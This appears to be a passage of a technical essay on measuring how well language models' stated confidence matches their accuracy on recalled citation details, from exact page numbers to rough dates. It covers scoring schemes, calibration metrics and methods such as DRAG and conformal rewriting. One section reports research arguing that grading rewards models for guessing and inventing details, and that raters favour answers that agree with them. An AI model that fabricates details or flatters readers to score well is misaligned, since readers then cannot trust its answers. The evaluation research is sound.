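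Some answers are hard to classify. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained, and 11 of them contained false statements about related subjects. In other cases, a model explained a similar real term instead of the invented one, without saying so. With references, a model might give the correct first page of a different paper. Asking it to repeat the title and authors along with the page number would help the tester catch this.

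Style can also reveal that a work is invented. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only short sequences of letters and words to separate their unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. Given one question of each kind, it ranked the unanswerable one as more suspicious 98% of the time. Its clues included the words "observatory", "composer" and "festival". A language model could therefore abstain because a question looks artificial, without checking whether it knows the answer.

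A tester can run the same kind of classifier on real and invented titles, and rewrite the invented ones if the classifier can tell them apart. Building invented titles from parts of real ones makes them harder to spot, but it increases the risk of the error that GPT-4 made with Hillier and Lieberman. A tester can avoid both problems by using real papers published after the model's training ended.

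### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers don't show. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such information with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into many features. Some features became active when the model recognized the name of an athlete or a film, and others when it didn't. By strengthening these features, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or make up facts about ones it didn't know.

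These features respond to the person or thing in the question. If a model's confidence in a reference came only from such a feature, its confidence would be the same for the paper's author, year and page number, as in the invented example with four works. The features may therefore help to detect made-up papers but not wrong page numbers in real ones.

Ling and colleagues looked for signs that a model had the right answer when it abstained. They examined which answer each layer favored in three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. They report that the middle layers preserve the correct answer and that later layers override it with "Unknown". In the three models from their main experiment, they also used a classifier to identify the conclusion of the reasoning before each abstention. It found the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the wrong one nearly as often, in 37.4%.

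A tester could look for a signal for individual fields in the model trained on records with one field missing. A simple classifier would use the model's internal activity just before it answers to predict whether the record included the field being asked about. The tester would train the classifier on some of the invented works and test it on the rest, comparing only fields of the same work. If the classifier did better than chance, the model's internal activity would contain information about which details the model had learned, even if its stated confidence was the same for every field.

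## Scoring confidence at each level of detail

A test that marks each page number as right or wrong treats an answer that misses by two pages like one that misses by two hundred. Suppose two models each give the exact first page of 7 chapters out of 20. One misses most of the other 13 by a few pages, while the other's wrong answers are scattered through the book. Both score 35%, but only the first has a rough idea of where the remaining chapters begin. Scoring the same answers several times, with a wider margin each time, reveals this difference. The tester also needs to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy at each margin, because a model that is 80% sure of its page numbers may give the exact page far less often than that, but come within a few pages about 80% of the time.

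### Nested levels and unlike fields

Levels of detail are nested when a right answer at one level is automatically right at every coarser level. An answer that gives the exact page is also within 5 pages and within 25 pages of the truth. A model's probabilities for one answer should therefore satisfy

P(exact page) ≤ P(within 5 pages) ≤ P(within 25 pages)

If a model gives 70% for the exact page and 60% for "within 5 pages", the two probabilities are inconsistent, and the tester can tell without knowing the right page.

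Titles, volumes and page numbers are separate fields. Getting the page right doesn't make the title right, so confidence can be higher for either. Niimi found that titles are usually easier than pages, though court decisions may reverse this. The only logical constraint is that confidence in the whole record can't exceed confidence in its least certain field, because the record is right only if every field is. A single confidence score for a record can also hide poor calibration on its fields. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) found that models such as Llama-2-7b seemed well calibrated on whole responses but did much worse on individual facts.

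The tester also has to choose what "close" means. GPT-4.1's answer of 945 for the Lewis paper matches the first three digits of the right page, 9459, but is 8,514 pages away, so it fails at every level measured in pages.

Models often break the rule for nested claims. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked seven models for the probability of uncertain claims and of more specific and more general versions of them. On average, the models gave the specific version a lower probability than the original in 58% of pairs and the general version a higher one in 72%. Ties counted as failures, which penalizes models for rounding. When the researchers averaged over the five numbers GPT-4o was most likely to give, its score rose from 66% to 76% for specific versions and from 74% to 83% for general ones. Rounding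 may therefore explain some of the failures, but not all of them.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared confidence on two-step questions with confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the answer to the first. The second step alone is logically easier, but a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was less confident on it 31% of the time. Some of these cases may be consistent, because the model may be mistaken about the first step. Suppose it wrongly attributes Jones's book to Smith, and can give Smith's birthplace but not Jones's. It will be confident when asked where the book's author was born, but unsure when told that the author is Jones. Page ranges avoid this problem because every level of detail concerns the same number.

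### GRANOLA's ordered answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced GRANOLA, a scheme for scoring answers at several levels of detail. Each question has an ordered list of answer sets, from most to least specific. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the first set contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", the second could contain "London" and the third "UK".

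The scorer finds the most specific level, *i*, at which the model's answer matches. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches at any level and 0 otherwise. Informativeness gives less credit for coarser matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches

A match at the first level always earns 1, and λ (lambda) controls how quickly the credit falls after that.

Yona and colleagues built their dataset from EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works. They looked up short descriptions of each question's subject and answer in Wikidata, then had Google's PaLM 2-L write increasingly coarse answers. About 30% of the names matched several Wikidata entries, and the researchers took the one with the lowest identification number. This rule picks the German capital for "Berlin", but it picks the Los Angeles neighborhood for a question about the author of a work called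 *Hollywood*. They had a model flag such mismatches and removed 1,409 questions, or 9.5%. The final dataset has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

Yona and colleagues then checked 124 questions and their 358 answers by hand. All the answers were factually correct, but 6% of cases included an uninformative answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. In another 9%, the answers were in the wrong order, as when "a public university in Utah" came after "a public university".

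With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-L matched the most specific answer to 49.5% of the questions and only a coarser one to another 5.6%. Counting coarser answers added little partly because GRANOLA gives no credit for the wrong city in the right country. The model has to answer with the country, which it rarely did. A method called DRAG, which merges several answers into a coarser one, raised the gain to nearly 20 points. With page numbers, however, the tester can give credit for a specific page number that is close to the right one by measuring the distance between them, so the model doesn't have to give a range.

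An automatic measure of similarity in meaning can't replace the ordered answers, because it barely separates coarse but correct answers from wrong ones. For PaLM 2-L, the average scores were 0.28 for coarse but correct answers, 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.83 for specific correct answers.

Yona and colleagues also point out that coarse answers are easier to guess. In a 300-page book, a blind guess has up to a 17% chance of landing within 25 pages of the right page and a 0.3% chance of hitting it exactly. In a proceedings volume of 16,384 pages, the chance of landing within 25 pages is only 0.3%. The tester therefore needs a guess rate for each level of detail. Suppose a model places 85% of chapter openings within 25 pages, but spacing the chapters evenly through the book would place 50% of them that close. By the earlier formula, the model has stored the rough position of about (0.85 − 0.50)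 / (1 − 0.50) = 70% of the chapters.

### How much a coarse answer should count

The choice of λ can decide which model wins. The invented models below each answered 20 page questions.

| | Exact | Off by 1–5 pages | Off by 6–25 pages | Further off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Model B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

If λ is 0, every match earns full credit, and Model A wins by 0.85 to 0.55. If λ is 0.69, each step halves the credit, and A wins by 0.54 to 0.49. With a very large λ, only exact answers count, and B wins by 0.45 to 0.35. The lead changes at a λ of about 1, and the formula gives no reason to choose a value above or below that.

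GRANOLA's levels also vary from question to question. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) used the GRANOLA dataset to train a tool that measures how coarse a phrase is. They note that PaLM 2-L determined the number of levels and followed no fixed sequence such as city, state and country. "England" appears 487 times, at different positions in different lists. With the same λ, an answer of "England" therefore earns less credit if the list includes the county before it.

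Page ranges avoid this because the tester uses the same widths for every question, but the widths are still arbitrary. Testers could instead weight each level by the information it carries. In a 300-page book, the exact page carries 8.2 bits, a range of 5 pages either way carries 4.8 and a range of 25 pages either way carries 2.6, so the credits would be 1, 0.58 and 0.31. In the 16,384-page volume, they would be 1, 0.75 and 0.59, because narrowing the answer to 51 pages rules out many more pages. This bases the weights on something measurable, but a reader who needs an exact citation may still have no use for a near miss. It is safer to report accuracy at each level and use a weighted score only as a supplement.

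### Three measures of confidence

For each answer, the tester needs the confidence the model gives at each level, *c*, and a number, *y*, that is 1 if the answer is right at that level and 0 if it isn't. Three standard measures use these numbers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and calculates

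ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and the other terms are that bin's average accuracy and confidence. Zero is best. Because ECE ignores the direction of the errors, the tester should also report the overall gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual confidence figures:

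Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

A Brier score of zero is best, and a model that gives 50% confidence for every answer scores 0.25. The score needs no bins and reflects both calibration and discrimination. It also depends on how hard the level is. If a share *a* of the answers at a level is right, giving *a* as the confidence every time scores *a*(1 − *a*), so that is the score to beat at that level.

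AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual name for the measure of discrimination described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A model needs both good calibration and good discrimination. As Matta and colleagues point out, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a reader can't use its confidence to tell which answers to trust.

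### An invented example with twenty answers

Suppose a model gives 20 page numbers, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 70%, for an average of 80%. Seven of the 20 are exact, 12 are within 5 pages and 17 are within 25. Of the ten given with 90% confidence, five are exact, eight are within 5 pages and nine are within 25. The tester uses the same confidence figures to score all three levels.

| Level | Accuracy | Gap | ECE | Brier score | Brier score to beat | AUROC |
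|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact page | 0.35 | +0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Within 5 pages | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Within 25 pages | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

For the exact page, the ECE comes from two bins. Answers in the 90% bin are right half the time, and those in the 70% bin are right a fifth of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.40 and 0.50, which average to 0.45.

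The same confidence is far too high when the answer must be the exact page and slightly too low when it only has to be within 25 pages. The model is best calibrated at the coarsest level, but its confidence best separates right from wrong answers at the middle level.

The tester's question has to name the level of detail, as in "How likely is it that the chapter begins exactly on this page?" or "How likely is it that the chapter begins no more than 5 pages from this one?" If the tester asked only "How sure are you of this page number?", these results wouldn't establish that the model is overconfident. Its answer of 80% might have been the probability that the number was roughly right, and for that, 80% is a good estimate. As with separate fields, the tester should ask about each level in a new session.

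Pooling the levels would hide miscalibration at individual levels. If the model had given 60% confidence every time, its average confidence would match its accuracy over the 60 judgments, since 36 are right. But it would be 25 percentage points too confident that it had the exact page and 25 points too cautious about being within 25 pages.

### Confidence from repeated answers

A tester can also estimate confidence from how often repeated answers agree, but the definition of agreement has to match the level of detail. If a model answers ten times and gives each page number from 141 to 150 once, the estimated confidence in any one of those pages is 10%. All ten answers are within 5 pages of 145, so the estimated confidence that the right page is in that range is 100%. With this method, confidence never falls as the range widens.

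If confidence is measured by counting only identical answers, it can fall as a question gets easier. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested this with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B went up from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence, measured by agreement among its answers, went down from 51.3% to 35.9%. This happened because the model divided its answers among several correct ones. The same would happen if a model were asked which page a chapter begins on and the page differed between editions.

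*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a rule for grouping answers. A model can be calibrated under one rule but not another, so good calibration on decades doesn't imply good calibration on years. In the paper's experiments, models trained only to predict the next token were well calibrated on the meaning of short answers. Models trained further as assistants often weren't, and neither were models that reasoned before answering.

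Their definition requires fixed groups, such as decades or blocks of 50 pages, which can separate close answers like 1999 and 2001. A range centered on the model's answer avoids this, but it doesn't produce fixed groups. Page 105 is within 5 pages of both 100 and 110, for example, but those two are 10 pages apart. The theory therefore applies directly to decades and blocks, but not to these ranges.

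### Studies with more than one level

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure calibration at nested levels, and none seems to do so for bibliographic details recalled from memory. The closest study is the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues. As in the invented example, average confidence was much too high at the narrowest level (within one year) and too low at the widest (within 20 years).

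Individual models differed widely from these averages. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as questions became harder, either because the range was narrower or because of the person's age and sex. On this measure, a slope of 0 means confidence fell as fast as accuracy, and a slope near 1 means confidence barely changed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, had a slope of 0.05. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 1.00, so it gave about the same confidence whether it had to be right within one year or within twenty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models.

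The models could work out these probabilities from general knowledge of life expectancy, but they can't do that for a page number. A model that adjusts its confidence well in this test may not do so when it has to judge its own memory.

A tester can also fix the confidence and let the model choose the range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, posed questions that called for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and asked for ranges that should contain the right answer 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, so asking for more confidence hardly changed its accuracy. A bibliographic test would ask for a range of pages that is 90% likely to contain the start of a chapter. The score has to penalize wide ranges as well as misses, because otherwise a model could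 score well by always giving the book's full page range.

Finer levels don't always produce overconfidence. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) reports calibration errors for software that estimates where the people who wrote posts live. The error was 0.16 for world regions and 0.57 for US states, but the software's confidence was too low at both levels. It got about three-quarters of the states right, and its accuracy on them barely varied with its confidence. Because the software is a location classifier, not a language model answering questions, the result shows only that calibration can differ sharply between levels.

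Other studies use the word "level" differently. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), a level is the amount of information given to the model. The trivia benchmark *GRACE* (2025), unrelated to the Canadian law study of the same name, gives increasingly easy clues to the same answer. Both test whether confidence rises as the question gets easier, rather than as the required answer gets less precise. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), the levels are single claims and whole sentences, which are closer to different bibliographic fields than to more and less precise versions of one answer.

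### Sampling error and clustered answers

Twenty answers are too few to measure calibration precisely. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error that works for small samples, gives these 95% ranges for the invented example.

| Level | Right answers | Likely range of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact page | 7 of 20 | 18–57% |
| Within 5 pages | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| Within 25 pages | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |

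The average confidence of 80% is well above the first range, so the model is clearly overconfident about exact pages. It is just above the second range. It falls inside the third, so the gap of −0.05 at the coarsest level could easily be due to chance.

The more common formula, based on the normal distribution, would put the upper end of the last range above 100%. If none of the 20 answers were right, it would give a range of 0 to 0%, as if the model could never be right, whereas the Wilson formula gives 0 to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

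ECE can also make a model look badly calibrated when the bins are small. A bin of two answers, each with 80% confidence, can only have an accuracy of 0, 50% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an average error of 0.26 in that bin. With 20 answers, two or three bins are enough. The tester should use the same bins when comparing models. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a way to calculate a margin of error for a related measure.

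Scoring each answer at three levels doesn't triple the sample. The 60 judgments in the example still come from 20 answers, and an exact answer is right at all three levels. Answers about different fields of one work aren't independent either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1 / *n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

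Here SE is the usual standard error, *n* is the number of answers, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two answers about the same work, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every such pair in both orders. If answers about the same work tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the margin of error grows. In three tests of Anthropic models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05.

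Suppose a tester asks for five bibliographic fields of each of 20 works, and the scores for any two fields of a work have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 answers then give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered standard errors, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these are also too small when there are few clusters. Adding works is therefore better than adding fields for measuring overall calibration, although comparing confidence between the fields of one work still requires several questions about it.

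## Getting answers only as precise as the model's knowledge

A model that has stored only a rough publication date for a book should answer "around 1960" and leave out the page number. People often adjust their answers this way, but models tend to give an exact year and page whether or not they have stored them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models answer less precisely when they have stored less detail.

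### How people choose a level of detail

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, ran three experiments on how people choose the precision of their answers. Forty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about dates and other quantities, each at two levels of detail. For example, they placed the fall of the Berlin Wall within a 2-year interval and within a 10-year interval. They then imagined testifying as experts before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to each question they would give.

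The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of all the answers they chose were right. The narrow answers they chose were right 50% of the time, compared with only 21% for the narrow answers they didn't choose, so they had some sense of when they could be precise.

When 32 other students also rated their confidence, they were 45% confident in their narrow answers on average, but only 28% of those answers were right. They were 71% confident in their wide answers, and 65% of those were right. At the same stated confidence, a wide answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than a narrow one. Michael and colleagues found a similar fault in models, whose confidence fell too little as the required range narrowed.

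In the last experiment, a correct wide answer earned one shekel and any wrong answer cost one. A correct narrow answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the other half. The students gave narrow answers to 19% of the two-shekel questions and 29% of the five-shekel ones. They earned 14.6 shekels on average. They would have earned 9.3 by always giving the wide answer and 3.5 by always giving the narrow one.

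The rule that best described their choices was to give the narrow answer if confidence in it was high enough, and otherwise to give the wide one. This rule predicted about 90% of the choices, with an average threshold of 74% confidence for two shekels and 58% for five. To maximize expected earnings, a student would have had to compare confidence in the two answers, but a rule based on that comparison predicted only 76% of the choices.

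Being able to answer vaguely helps people stay accurate as they forget. Goldsmith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people recalled a filmed robbery. The participants' statements were about 90% accurate both soon after the film and 40 days later, but the later ones were less precise. In *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, accuracy did fall over a week, but more slowly when people could choose how precisely to answer.

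People also avoid answers that are too vague to be useful. "Some time in the twentieth century" is a safe answer about most modern novels, but it seldom helps someone who asks for the date. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) therefore added a second requirement to the confidence threshold, a minimum level of informativeness.

### Why models give too much detail

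One likely reason is the format of the answer. Yona and colleagues suspect that models sometimes favor a familiar format, such as a full date, over factual accuracy. References have a particularly rigid format. Nearly every journal reference includes a year, a volume and page numbers, and the usual abbreviation for a missing year, "n.d.", means that the work carries no date, not that the person citing it has forgotten the date. Reference lists therefore give a model few examples of people leaving out a detail because they don't know it. Models can still leave fields blank, as GPT-4.1 mini did with the DOI for 38 of 50 publications in Boudourides's test.

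Another likely reason is how developers grade models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. They argue that ordinary grading encourages such guesses:

1. After learning to predict text, a model will produce some false statements about arbitrary facts, because it has seen too few examples of them.
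2. Later training should correct this, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.
3. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and models. These choices therefore tend to favor guessing.
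4. The same grading gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details. If the answer key has an exact date, "30 September" has some chance of earning a point, but "some time in autumn" has none.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers out of 10, and its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

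Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on ordinary accuracy, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

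They also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of early 2026. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But when a point was deducted for each wrong answer and the prompt included this rule, the check raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models also had lower accuracy but higher average scores with the check.

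Telling the models about the penalty helped on its own. Without the agreement check, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the one-point penalty for wrong answers. The models still guessed too much when the penalty was larger. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the incentive argument

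These experiments show which behavior scores higher, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models under different grading rules, so they haven't measured how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. A developer can evidently train a model not to guess even though most popular benchmarks reward guessing, since GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions.

The agreement check also seemed to help when wrong answers weren't penalized, raising Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.73. But abstaining was pointless under that rule, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

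Benchmarks may not be the main cause either. Developers also train models on ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that ratings that favor long, confident answers will lead models to make up details. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Changing the benchmarks would leave both pressures in place.

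The same paper describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This does not necessarily make better grading futile. Kalai and colleagues argue that a system could avoid false statements altogether by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true if "I don't know" counts as a mismatch with the truth in the proof.

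The main limitation of the proposed grading for bibliographic details is that it covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out degrees of error and other ways to express uncertainty, such as omitting details. Tests of these details therefore need a separate score for answers like "around 1960".

### A rule for choosing the level of detail

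Suppose an answer at some level of detail has probability *p* of being right and is worth *v* if it is, while a wrong answer costs *c*. Its expected score is

*p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The model should give the answer with the highest expected score, or leave the field empty if every expected score is below zero. In this invented example, the model can date a book's publication only approximately.

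| Answer | *p* | *v* | Score if *c* = 0 | Score if *c* = 0.5 | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −2.50 |
| "Around 1960" | 0.70 | 0.6 | **0.42** | **0.27** | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| "Mid-twentieth century" | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | **0.14** | −0.01 |

"Around 1960" is the best answer when the penalty for errors, *c*, is below 0.92. Between 0.92 and 3.8, the vaguest answer is best, though at *c* = 1 its lead is only 0.14 to 0.12. Above 3.8, the model should leave the year out. The exact year is never the best answer here, even with no penalty for errors, because its extra value doesn't make up for its low chance of being right.

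The values depend on what the reader needs. Someone looking for early reviews of the book may find "around 1960" almost as useful as the exact year. In a formal bibliography, only the exact year is useful, so *v* is zero for the other two answers. The model then has to choose between the exact year and an empty field, and it should give the year only if *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). Kalai and colleagues use the same threshold. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%.

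The rule works only if the probabilities are realistic. Suppose the model assigns "1961" a 60% chance of being right when the true chance is 30%. At *c* = 0.5, it will calculate a score of 0.40 and give the exact year, but its actual average score will be −0.05, when "around 1960" would have averaged 0.27. Models are often most overconfident about their most precise answers, so a tester should estimate *p* from the model's results on works with known details rather than from its stated confidence.

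A tester can also put the scoring in the prompt, for example 1 point for the exact year, 0.6 for a date within five years, 0 for an empty field and −0.5 for an error. GPT-5 improved when it was told the penalty, which suggests that this might help, but in that experiment it could only answer or abstain.

### Keeping what several answers share

DRAG, which Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds a suitable level of detail by comparing multiple answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the output. A language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

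Their example is the birth date of Mark Bils, an economist born on 1 December 1958. ChatGPT gave 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but they share a year, so DRAG would return "1958".

On the GRANOLA questions, DRAG's accuracy is nearly 20 percentage points higher when coarse answers count as correct than when they don't. This is the gain DRAG is known for, but both scores are for DRAG's own answers. The improvement over ordinary answering was smaller. The medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 normally got about 45% of the questions exactly right, gave coarse but correct answers to about 5% and got 50% wrong. With DRAG, it got about 37% exactly right, gave coarse but correct answers to about 20%, got about 36% wrong and declined 7%. Correct answers of any kind therefore rose from about 50% to 57%.

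Yona and colleagues report that average informativeness also rose, even though the model gave fewer exact answers. With these rounded figures, that is possible only if a coarse answer receives more than about half the credit of an exact one. DRAG made the model less useful to a reader who needs exact references whenever it replaced a right answer with a vaguer one. But telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount and led it to decline about 20% of the questions, so DRAG gave the reader some information more often.

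The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, exact accuracy fell steeply, but accuracy at any level of detail stabilized. The researchers conclude that models know coarser facts about rare subjects. Some of these answers may be guesses, though. The researchers point out that a Russian-sounding name is enough to guess that someone was born in Russia. "Around 2020" may likewise be a good guess for the date of any paper on language models.

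The precision of DRAG's answers also depends on its settings. Sampling more answers, or sampling with more randomness, usually produces more disagreement and therefore a vaguer result. If a fourth answer put Bils's birth in 1962, DRAG could no longer return "1958", even if the first three answers reflected something the model had stored. A tester should choose these settings using works with known details and keep them fixed afterward.

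### Rewriting claims to meet an error limit

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, also replaced uncertain answers with vaguer ones, but they used questions with known answers to decide how vague to be. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and gradually add others, taking the most similar ones first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, 2019 comes before 2016, even if 2016 is the more frequent answer.
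3. Have a language model write a claim that covers the answers in each of these growing sets and excludes the others.
4. Use the questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

If λ is the number of answers that a claim must cover, *R*(λ) the resulting error rate on new questions and ε the chosen limit, the guarantee is

P(*R*(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

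With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, for instance, there is at least a 90% chance that a random selection of known questions leads to a λ that keeps the error rate on new questions at or below 20%.

The guarantee assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the known ones and that the grading is reliable. A λ chosen on famous papers may therefore fail on obscure ones. The limit applies to the average error rate, so an individual claim may have less than an 80% chance of being right. A model could stay within the limit overall while making most of its errors on page numbers.

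Jiang and colleagues tested the method on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using half of SimpleQA to choose λ and the other half to check the results. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits, which ranged from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest limit allowed more than half the claims to be wrong. The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, an easier test based on real Google searches.

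They report that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2% on SimpleQA. The comparison isn't fair, because they accepted vague claims from the small model, while GPT-4o's score counts only specific answers. GPT-4o also wrote the vaguer claims and may have added some of its own knowledge to them.

Making a claim vaguer makes it safer but can also make it useless. When the researchers told Llama to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". They then trained it on claims they had rewritten. For a person supposedly born on 8 May 1994, the trained model gave the full date when asked for a guess and "1994" when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that the person was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which tells the reader almost nothing.

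Earlier conformal methods break a long answer into separate claims and delete the uncertain ones. This works for a reference with one doubtful field, since the rest is still useful. It doesn't help when the answer is a single claim, such as a book's year, because deleting it leaves nothing. Rewriting the year less precisely can keep the decade. For page numbers in a large proceedings volume, however, deletion may be better, because a range of several thousand pages is hardly more useful than an empty field.

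### The methods on one partly known reference

The year (2020) and first page (9459) of the paper by Lewis and colleagues show where these methods differ. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and each method uses agreement among the answers to judge confidence. The table shows three invented sets of answers. For the choice rule, *c* is 0.5, and a year within one year of the correct date is worth 0.6.

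| Method | Year: 2020 six times, 2019 twice, 2021 twice | First page: ten scattered numbers | Year: 2023 ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | 2019–2021 | Empty | 2023 |
| Agreement between two answers | Usually 2020 or empty | Empty | 2023 |
| DRAG | Around 2020 | Empty or a very wide range | 2023 |
| Conformal rewriting | 2020 or a range, depending on the error limit | A very wide range | 2023 |
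| Deleting claims | 2020 or empty, depending on the error limit | Empty | 2023 |

In the year column with mixed answers, the choice rule gives "2020" a score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the three-year range a score of 0.60. The agreement check allows only a single year or an empty field. Two answers drawn at random would match 44% of the time, and a matching pair would be right 82% of the time. If the two answers differed, the model would leave the field empty, even though all its answers were within a year of the truth.

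Every method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, such as 2023, the year GPT-4.1 gave for this paper in Niimi's test. DRAG then has no differing answers to generalize, and conformal rewriting produces the same claim however many answers it must cover. If many questions have such unanimous errors, no value of λ will meet a strict error limit.

For numbers, a simpler conformal method can catch some of these errors because it doesn't depend on disagreement. The tester takes 99 works with known dates, chosen in the same way as the works of interest, and records how many years off the model's answer is for each. If the 90th smallest error is three years, a range of three years either side of the model's answer has at least a 90% chance of containing the right year for a new work. For the Lewis paper, an answer of 2023 would become 2020–2026, which includes the right year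 even though the model never gave it.

This guarantee also holds only on average, so a range calculated from both famous and obscure works could be too wide for the famous ones and too narrow for the obscure ones. The tester should calculate a separate range for each citation stratum. For first pages, the same method would probably give ranges thousands of pages wide for most papers, and the model should then leave the page number out.

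## Repeating the test with web search switched on

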